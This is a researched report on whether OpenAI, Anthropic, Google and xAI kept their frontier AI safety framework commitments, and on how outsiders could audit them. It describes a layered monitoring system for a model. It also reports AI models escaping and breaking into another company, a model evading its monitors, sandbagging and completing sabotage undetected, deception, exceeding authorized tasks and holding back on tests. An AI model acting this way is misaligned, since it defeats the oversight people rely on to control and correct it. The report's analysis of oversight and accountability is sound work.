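OpenAI had not published one when it announced that Astra might be Critical. Its 7 August post listed types of protection, including isolated test environments, limits on network access, encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring. On 18 August it added detail about how the monitoring would work:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token, a short piece of text, that it produces.
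2. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.
3. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after suspicious activity comes to light.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

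OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. This is one of the clearest signs that the company changed what it did, because an unimplemented plan would not need that computing power.

OpenAI's 1 September post confirming the Critical tier contained the closest thing to a standard for it. The post set the goals that safeguards should stop malicious users from carrying out the attacks that define the tier, and should detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier. The framework requires the company to specify a standard but not to publish it, so OpenAI may have had a fuller version internally, but outsiders had no way to check.

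The published goals also have no pass mark. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by about four fifths:

(41 − 8.5) / 41 = 79%

That is a large improvement, and other safeguards might stop some of the remaining requests. But OpenAI did not say what score would have been too low for release, so nobody outside the company could reject Astra on the same basis that a plant engineer can reject a SIL 2 function whose probability of failure is above 1%.

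The evidence on misalignment is mixed. In tests modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes complete sabotage tasks, without being detected.

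OpenAI disclosed this problem and argued that Astra was less likely to break security rules. That may be true, but monitoring was supposed to be the backup if alignment failed, and OpenAI released its first Critical model knowing that monitoring had become less reliable in at least some conditions.

### Separating the threshold from the incident

OpenAI would probably have tightened its security in the summer of 2026 even without a Critical tier. One of its models had just helped break into another company, and OpenAI had strong legal and commercial reasons to prevent a repeat. Its posts give some indication of what prompted each action:

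| Action | What OpenAI linked it to |
|---|---|
| Stopping leading models that could run code or use internet tools in research systems | The incident |
| Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | Mainly the incident |
| Monitoring all use of Astra with tools | The threshold |
| Applying the strictest security to Astra, and pausing work that fell short | The threshold |
| Holding back the largest training run | Both |
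| Limiting access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions | The threshold |

The two-week pause is the hardest to classify. Fortune (2026) reported that it was OpenAI's first safety-related pause in development and that the framework had committed the company to pausing once a model became Critical. But at the time, OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening and not simply as a reaction to the incident. On 1 September, however, the company wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its training systems. It never said when the pause began, which makes it harder to tell whether Astra's test results could have caused it.

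The threshold's clearest effects were specific to Astra. They included extra monitoring from 7 August, stricter security, paused workloads and limited access after release. OpenAI might have made fewer of these changes, or made them later, if the framework had not given it a reason to treat Astra differently. The incident contributed at least as much as the threshold to the broader slowdown in training.

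The incident also raised the possibility that OpenAI had crossed the Critical threshold earlier. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026) appeared on 25 July, 13 days before the Astra announcement. Calvin thought the unreleased model involved in the incident seemed to meet the Critical definition, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed. If they were right, OpenAI should have halted that model's development in July.

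Johnston also saw a possible defence for OpenAI. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the incident were serious enough to meet it. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the model's tier. It later called Astra its first Critical model, which implied that it had not rated the model in the incident Critical, but readers can't judge that decision without the test results.

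The incident also made the February dispute more important. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs, so it missed some other uses of models with tools. The company later tested the safeguards in place on the customer version at the time and concluded they would have prevented the incident.

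OpenAI therefore had stronger safeguards on outside users' access than on some of its own research, even though it had recognized in its framework that a High model could be dangerous inside the company. Five months earlier, the Midas Project had warned about misalignment safeguards for internal use. Complying in February might not have prevented the incident, because a cybersecurity test may not count as "large-scale internal deployment". But the models reportedly acted on their own for days, which made it much harder for OpenAI to argue that its High models lacked long-range autonomy.

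### Later pauses and new rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports another pause soon afterwards. From 20 September to 1 October, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. This pause was slightly shorter than the two-week pause in the summer but covered evaluation as well as training. Both pauses followed incidents rather than a model's move to a higher tier.

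OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

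OpenAI gave up its planned release of GPT-6.1, which was a stronger response than anything it did to Astra in August. It based that decision on tests of how the model tended to behave, whereas the High and Critical thresholds are based on what a model is able to do. Capability and behavior are connected, because a Critical model needs safeguards against misalignment and a badly behaved model is harder to make safe. OpenAI had also tightened its alignment requirements in August in response to both the incident and Astra's test results. The Critical tier may therefore have contributed to the decision indirectly.

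The August promise to revise the framework was itself late by OpenAI's own expectations, since the company had planned an update before any model reached Critical. In November *Managing frontier AI risk* set out several new rules:

- OpenAI must prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.
- It must review a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before release.
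- It must train its leading models without live internet access, while its strongest models continually test whether the containment holds.
- A central system must be able to stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The reviews address a weakness in the 2025 framework, which let OpenAI choose when in development to assess a dangerous model. The 35-second limit starts only when someone gives the order, so it doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem or decide what to do. But an outsider could test the limit, and in the same month OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company.

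## What have Anthropic, Google and xAI done at their thresholds?

Anthropic added substantial safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. Nine months later it dropped its promise to pause if it could not protect more dangerous models well enough. Google said its existing tests covered a much stronger version of Gemini, although its framework appeared to call for new tests. xAI released a model that did not meet the company's own numerical limit, and later removed the limit.

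The Midas Project, the campaign group that accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, compiled most of the disputed cases. Gallagher, writing for the group, argues that companies seem not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Where the companies' own documents cover the same facts, they mostly confirm the group's account but correct it in places.

### Anthropic's levels and the duty to pause

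An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of safeguards that Anthropic requires for models at a given level of danger. ASL-3 is stricter than ASL-2 and aims mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic described both levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The policy's force came from this commitment, which, read plainly, required Anthropic to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

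A footnote allowed an exception to the duty, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes how that exception widened. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it applied whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but said it would press the American government to act.

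Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy in less than three years:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set the levels and the duty to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; Anthropic must argue that a model is far from a threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
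| 2.2 | May 2025 | Weaker security requirement against insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general duty to pause; regular public risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of the threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust can request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Another revision of the threshold for automated research |

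Anthropic revised some of its testing rules after failing to follow them. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the safety buffer the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. It argued that less hurried tests would be better, which is plausible, but with a longer interval a dangerous ability could also go unnoticed for longer.

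### ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The most important addition was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also used access controls to exempt trusted users from the classifiers, paid outsiders to find ways past them, and gathered intelligence about attackers.

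On security, its October 2024 plan required that access to the model's weights be temporary and authorized by more than one person. Staff computers would run only approved software, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders.

Anthropic did all this without proof that the threshold had been crossed. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which left the level of risk unclear. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Since version 2.0, the policy had required Anthropic to argue that a model was safely below a threshold, so uncertainty favoured the stronger safeguards.

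Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are some of the best evidence that a risk tier changed an AI company's conduct. Anthropic published its plans for them seven months before activating them, and it credits its policy with driving the work on classifiers. The company is judging its own policy, but the early plans support its account. Other developers later built similar biological-weapons filters, so Anthropic might eventually have built its own without a threshold, but the policy probably made it act earlier.

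### The change eight days earlier

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard it was about to apply. The standard already didn't require Anthropic to be able to stop model theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working under a government's influence. Version 2.2 extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

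The company explained the change in the policy's log. It argued that the danger from biological weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a general method of defeating the filters than from theft. It also said that few employees could steal a model.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because one thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The number of capable thieves affects how likely this is, but not how much harm it would do. The change may still have been reasonable, because protecting against skilled insiders is very hard and the filters addressed a more likely danger. But because of the timing, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company could have met the standard as it stood on 13 May.

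### Why Anthropic dropped the duty to pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite of February 2026:

- Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. It could apply safeguards as a precaution, but "we are not sure" was a poor argument for asking rivals and governments to do the same.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
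- Some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

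Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that the old policy also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a positive finding could force a very costly slowdown. That pressure is a motive for underclassification, though Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under it. The remark supported a change he had led, but it was also an awkward admission for his employer.

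Anthropic's decisions about whether models had crossed its thresholds had become close by the time it rewrote its policy. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to produce a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". When it rewrote the policy on 24 February, it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that could double the pace of AI progress.

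As it had promised, Anthropic published a report on possible sabotage by models like Opus 4.6, which covered part of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. But when Anthropic was unsure in May 2025 whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the higher tier's safeguards. In February 2026, it responded to such doubt with the report and then a new threshold.

### Was it a broken promise?

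Gallagher says Anthropic dropped its "core commitment", and quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". The Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, called the companies' frameworks comparatively toothless in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It urged Anthropic to reverse its version 3.0 change but praised the policy's detail.

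Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They note that the footnote had always made the pause conditional, and they had doubted that Anthropic would stop. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the exception, or openly drop the promise and offer something in return. They preferred the third option and thought the second would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk. They also thought Anthropic could have kept more firm commitments, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing very capable models.

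Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so it did not breach the text, and it kept its existing ASL-3 protections. But the critics have a good point about how it presented the promise to pause. As Williams and Freund observe, many people believed the pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. The episode is also a clear case of time inconsistency. The pause was easy to promise in 2023, when the higher levels were far away, and Anthropic withdrew the promise as they came near.

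### What the current policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version listed in early December. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon for people with basic technical training | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly likelier to cause a catastrophe |
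| Help with novel weapons for well-resourced teams | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against theft by many state attackers |
| Misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems | Report on abilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier |
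| Automated research | Security research, full records of AI development, alignment tests and better internal attacks on its own filters | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious staff and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for misaligned AI, but doesn't guarantee it. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. If it justifies a decision mainly by citing the risks rivals already create, its board and oversight trust must approve the report.

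The duty to delay survives in two situations, a detail that Gallagher leaves out. Both concern models that have crossed the automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
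- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither situation covers a close race in which one rival is careless, the case that worried Anthropic most. The company can still choose to pause, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so in other circumstances. An outsider would struggle to prove that either duty had been triggered, because both depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

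### The biology thresholds in autumn 2026

Version 3.3 changed the definition of a novel weapon. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the higher biology threshold if it significantly helped a capable team produce weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under version 3.3, potential damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough, but the test of the model's ability is more specific. The model must be able to replace a scarce expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

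One change makes the threshold easier to cross and the other makes it harder, so it's hard to say which effect is larger. The threshold is now closer to something experts could test, for example by checking whether a team with the model can complete steps that normally require such a specialist.

In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September 2026, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower of the two biology thresholds, which covers known types of weapon. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

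The lower threshold affected how Anthropic released the November model, which it offered in two forms built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos 5.2. This follows the design of ASL-3, which applies filters to most people and exempts trusted users. Eighteen months after activation, Anthropic was still taking the required action, though the public cannot tell from the release terms how well the filters work.

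### A threshold crossed in a prospectus

According to Zinner (2026) in the newsletter *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic disclosed on 10 November 2026 that it had crossed the threshold for automated research. The disclosure was in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

One way to cross this threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect twice the normal rate of progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. The policy gives an example. If normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one:

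9 × 9 = 81

The increase must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold by specifying that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if AI made that pace dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

Anthropic based its November finding on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it judged that this model had not met the threshold. The two judgments are compatible because the policy counts expected progress as well as progress already made. Acting on a forecast is sensible here because a speed-up can be measured only after the research that caused it.

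The crossing may have come earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR derived a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, against the required 2. In the policy's example, that is a 76-fold increase instead of an 81-fold one:

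9^1.97 ≈ 76

Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. The gap was so small that a slightly different estimate of normal progress could reverse that conclusion.

Anthropic had already begun some of the work it planned for this threshold. By April it had launched its ambitious security research projects. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October, almost three months early, it completed an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters. The system was meant to match or beat all the participants in Anthropic's public bounty programme. In November, Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of crossing the threshold.

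On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development but described a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable".

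Anthropic paused releases nine months after it dropped its general commitment to do so. The threshold may have contributed, since the announcement came 20 days after the filing, but Amodei presented the company's steps as a demonstration of principles for future laws. Pausing general release also covers less than the old promise, which included training. A powerful model stays in use inside the company, where the risks from automated research are greatest.

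### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test made up of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026) says the organization behind the test verified the results.

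Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, requires new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for Deep Think. A spokesperson answered that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) had come out three months earlier. When the group asked again, Google said that it had also carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

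A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes as the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series and Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update, and that the public had used it for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove it. A model can score much higher when it has more time to reason, so Google could have raised the score without changing the underlying model. But that defence doesn't answer the rule, which depends on performance and not on which model produces it. A score 2.7 times as high is a material increase by any ordinary reading:

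84.6 / 31.1 = 2.7

Google's framework covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and a better puzzle-solving score might not mean more ability in any of them. Google could give that as a reason to expect reassuring results from new tests, but it would not justify skipping them.

Google's later answer is stronger. If the company ran adequate evaluations before the launch, it may have complied with the rule Gallagher quotes, which requires evaluations but does not mention publishing them. The remaining dispute would then be about evidence, because Google said it had tested the model but the public had no results to check that claim against.

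### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had an unusually clear threshold. Its risk management framework of August 2025 used MASK, a test that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. The model counts as dishonest on a question if it holds a consistent belief and then explicitly contradicts it. xAI (2025) set its criterion for deployment as "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2".

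xAI's framework, dated 20 August 2025, limits a model's dishonesty rate to below 50%. This standard is easy to check but low, because a model could lie on 49 questions out of 100 and still pass. On 26 August, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI offered the model to businesses and through other companies' products anyway.

Gallagher says that xAI justified this by arguing that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. The model card does not mention the threshold. It says that xAI did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". However, the card also says that xAI ran the test because people could use the model for general chat.

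xAI's view has some merit. It ran MASK without the tools the model would normally use for coding, so the score may be weak evidence of how honestly the model reports on its work. xAI also suggested that the high score came partly from safety training that taught the model to answer any request without clear harmful intent. Under the framework, the benefits of a particular type of release might also outweigh a risk found by one test.

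But xAI did not use that provision or compare the benefits with the risks. The limit applied to deployment in general, with no exception for coding. The framework also used MASK to judge the risk of losing control of a model, and a model that writes and runs code has more opportunity to cause a loss of control than one that only chats. xAI published the result but took no action that the limit required.

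A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, according to Gallagher, who calls this an honesty rate but evidently means dishonesty. xAI may have trained the model to lie less, which is what a limit should encourage. The result is also too close to the line to be certain. On a test of 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about three points:

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) = 0.031

Repeating the test could easily have put the model over the threshold. A single score just below a threshold isn't evidence of manipulation, but a careful company would want a wider margin.

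xAI kept the limit in its xAI (2025) framework of 30 December. By 30 June 2026 it was gone. xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", with a margin of safety, but gives no number for that. It also dropped a rule that models must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The newer framework covers more risks and describes a fuller process of assessment. But an outsider who finds a model lying 71.9% of the time can no longer show that xAI has broken a rule.

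### Four kinds of outcome

Together with OpenAI's two cases, these episodes fall into four groups:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Action taken | Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards; OpenAI's partial pause and added security for Astra |
| Scope disputed | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex; Google's Deep Think update |
| Threshold ignored | xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 |
| Rule changed | Anthropic's duty to pause; xAI's numerical limits |

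The groups overlap. Anthropic acted in May 2025 only after loosening part of the standard, and OpenAI's halt for Astra was narrower than its framework seemed to require. Anthropic's crossing of the automated-research threshold is too recent to assign to a group.

Seven cases at four companies are far too few to calculate a rate of compliance, especially since METR had counted twelve companies with frameworks by the end of 2025. The way the cases became public also skews the sample. The companies announced the two cases in which they acted, and Anthropic published its reasons for dropping the pause, but outsiders had to find most of the others by comparing documents. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog, spotted the xAI violation, and Drew then reported it in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. A critic's post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, also compared the score with the limit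 and noted that xAI had not directly acknowledged a violation.

Campaigners look for broken promises and have little reason to publicize promises that companies keep, so the list may make the industry look worse than it is. But it also leaves out any model that a company wrongly placed below a threshold. Outsiders caught xAI because it had published both a numerical limit and a test result that exceeded it. They would have had much less evidence if xAI had kept the result private or described the limit more vaguely.

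## How could outsiders check that an AI company kept its commitment?

Outsiders can read a company's framework and try the models it sells. To find out whether the company tested every model, judged the risk tier fairly and kept its safeguards running, they need records and access that only the company can give them. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, but both can still refuse requests for access and withhold some evidence from the published reports.

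### Is the text clear enough to check?

Outsiders can check a commitment only if it is specific enough to be broken. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two more researchers then reviewed all the results for consistency.

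The criteria fall into four groups that count equally towards the overall score:

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks and setting limits | Safeguards | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
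| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria describe an ideal that older industries took decades to approach. Much of the vagueness is still a choice, since a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most kept wide discretion over major steps such as pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

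The ranking should be read with some caution. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, before the company dropped its general duty to pause. SaferAI, which did the assessment, helped G42 write the framework that came third. Assessors who also look at conduct can reach very different results, as when AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5%.

A company with a low overall score can still make some commitments that outsiders can check. xAI scored only 16%, yet its numerical limit on dishonest answers was one of the easiest commitments to check.

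### What public information reveals

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models and protect the weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

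A zero in that study means the researchers found no public evidence. The company may have had excellent security and not disclosed it, or it may have had very little. Public information is least useful for safeguards like these, which companies have good reason to keep secret.

Outsiders also can't tell a rushed test from a thorough one if a disclosure, such as a survey answer, covers only whether outside testing took place. In its response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed METR among the outside groups that had tested its o3 model and said testers had received both early and final versions. But according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had little time to test o3 compared with earlier models and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

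### Five claims inside one commitment

Consider a typical commitment: if a model reaches a certain capability, certain safeguards will be in place before release. The company has kept it only if all of these claims are true:

| Claim | What would settle it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested every model the commitment covers | A full list of model versions, matched with dated test results and computing records | An auditor or evaluator inside the company |
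| The tests drew out each model's full ability | Repeat tests by outsiders with enough time, good tools and a version that doesn't refuse | An evaluator with special access to the model |
| The tier follows from the results | The criteria set before testing, the complete results and the written decision | A reviewer who can read unredacted documents |
| The safeguards were in place on the release date and worked | Dated system records, attempts to defeat the filters, a security inspection | Customers and government testers for the filters, a security auditor for protection against theft |
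| The safeguards are still running | Logs of changes and outages, surprise repeat tests | An evaluator with continuing access, and customers for the filters |

For the first claim, a reviewer could take a sample. Suppose that a company has 20 model versions and left two of them untested. A reviewer who picks five at random will miss both with probability

(18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) = 0.55

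and so has a 45% chance of catching at least one. Checking ten raises the chance to 76%, and checking 15 raises it to 95%. If the company had skipped only one version, a sample of five would catch it just 25% of the time.

With only 20 versions, the reviewer should compare the whole list with the test records, which takes little work. Sampling makes more sense for checks that take more work, such as repeating the tests. Both methods depend on a complete list. If the company leaves off the two untested versions, the reviewer can check the other 18 and find nothing wrong. The reviewer therefore needs a second source to check the list against, such as computing bills or records of which models employees could use.

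The claim about full ability is harder to check because a model may score low without lacking the ability. It may have refused, lacked a useful tool, or recognized the test and held back. An outside team can disprove the company's claim by getting a much better result, but getting the same result only makes the claim more plausible. Anyone can attempt this with a model whose weights are public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that were done without the companies' involvement. For a closed model, evaluators need the company's help, especially to read the model's raw written reasoning, which may show that it is holding back.

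Testers can estimate how well a filter works by sending it harmful requests. Suppose they send 300 chosen at random and the filter blocks them all. If the filter actually let through 1% of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But real attackers don't choose requests at random. They look for a weakness and then reuse it, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.3-Codex. A good test therefore needs skilled attackers as well as a large sample.

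Outsiders should find it easiest to check whether the safeguards came before the release, since they only need the date of each. They need repeated checks, some unannounced, to confirm that the safeguards are still running. The maker of the PIP breast implants passed audits for years partly because the auditors announced every visit.

### Compliance reviews

A compliance review checks whether a company has followed its own framework. Homewood and colleagues identify six questions in designing one: who does the review, what evidence the reviewer uses, how the reviewer judges compliance, how much the public learns, how the findings affect development and release, and when the review takes place. For each question they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach, so a company could start with a simple review and expand it later.

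The answers determine which of the five claims a review can test:

- **Reviewer:** An accounting firm knows how to trace records and spot gaps in them, but may be unable to tell a good model test from a poor one. A specialist evaluator can judge the test but may have little experience of auditing. A joint team would cover both.
- **Evidence:** Documents may be enough to check dates and the reasoning behind a tier. The reviewer needs access to the model to check its ability, and access to live systems to check that safeguards are running.
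- **Disclosure:** A bare verdict protects secrets but gives readers no way to judge the review. A summary of each breach and its importance would be more useful, and need not describe how to defeat a safeguard.
- **Timing:** A yearly review can find breaches only after the fact. A review before release could prevent one, but the reviewer would be working against a launch date.

Compliance reviews could have exposed several disputes over AI frameworks before they became public. A reviewer could have asked OpenAI before February 2026 whether a model rated High needed safeguards against misalignment, or asked xAI whether its limit on dishonest answers covered coding models. But the reviewer would need a rule for interpreting ambiguous wording, because a review would add little in these cases if the company's interpretation always prevailed.

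### Frontier auditing

The 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security and also evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards, so following a weak framework would not be enough. The auditors would examine released products, models in internal use, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. They would have deep but secure access to private information.

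The proposal ranks audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence their findings deserve, not by how dangerous the model is. It recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Some of the technical methods needed for the higher levels are not ready yet.

A published level would help readers tell a light review from a thorough one, which they can't do from a company's statement that it "worked with independent experts". According to the proposal, audits could still become box-ticking, so it calls for quality standards, stronger incentives for companies to take part and a rapid increase in the number of qualified auditors.

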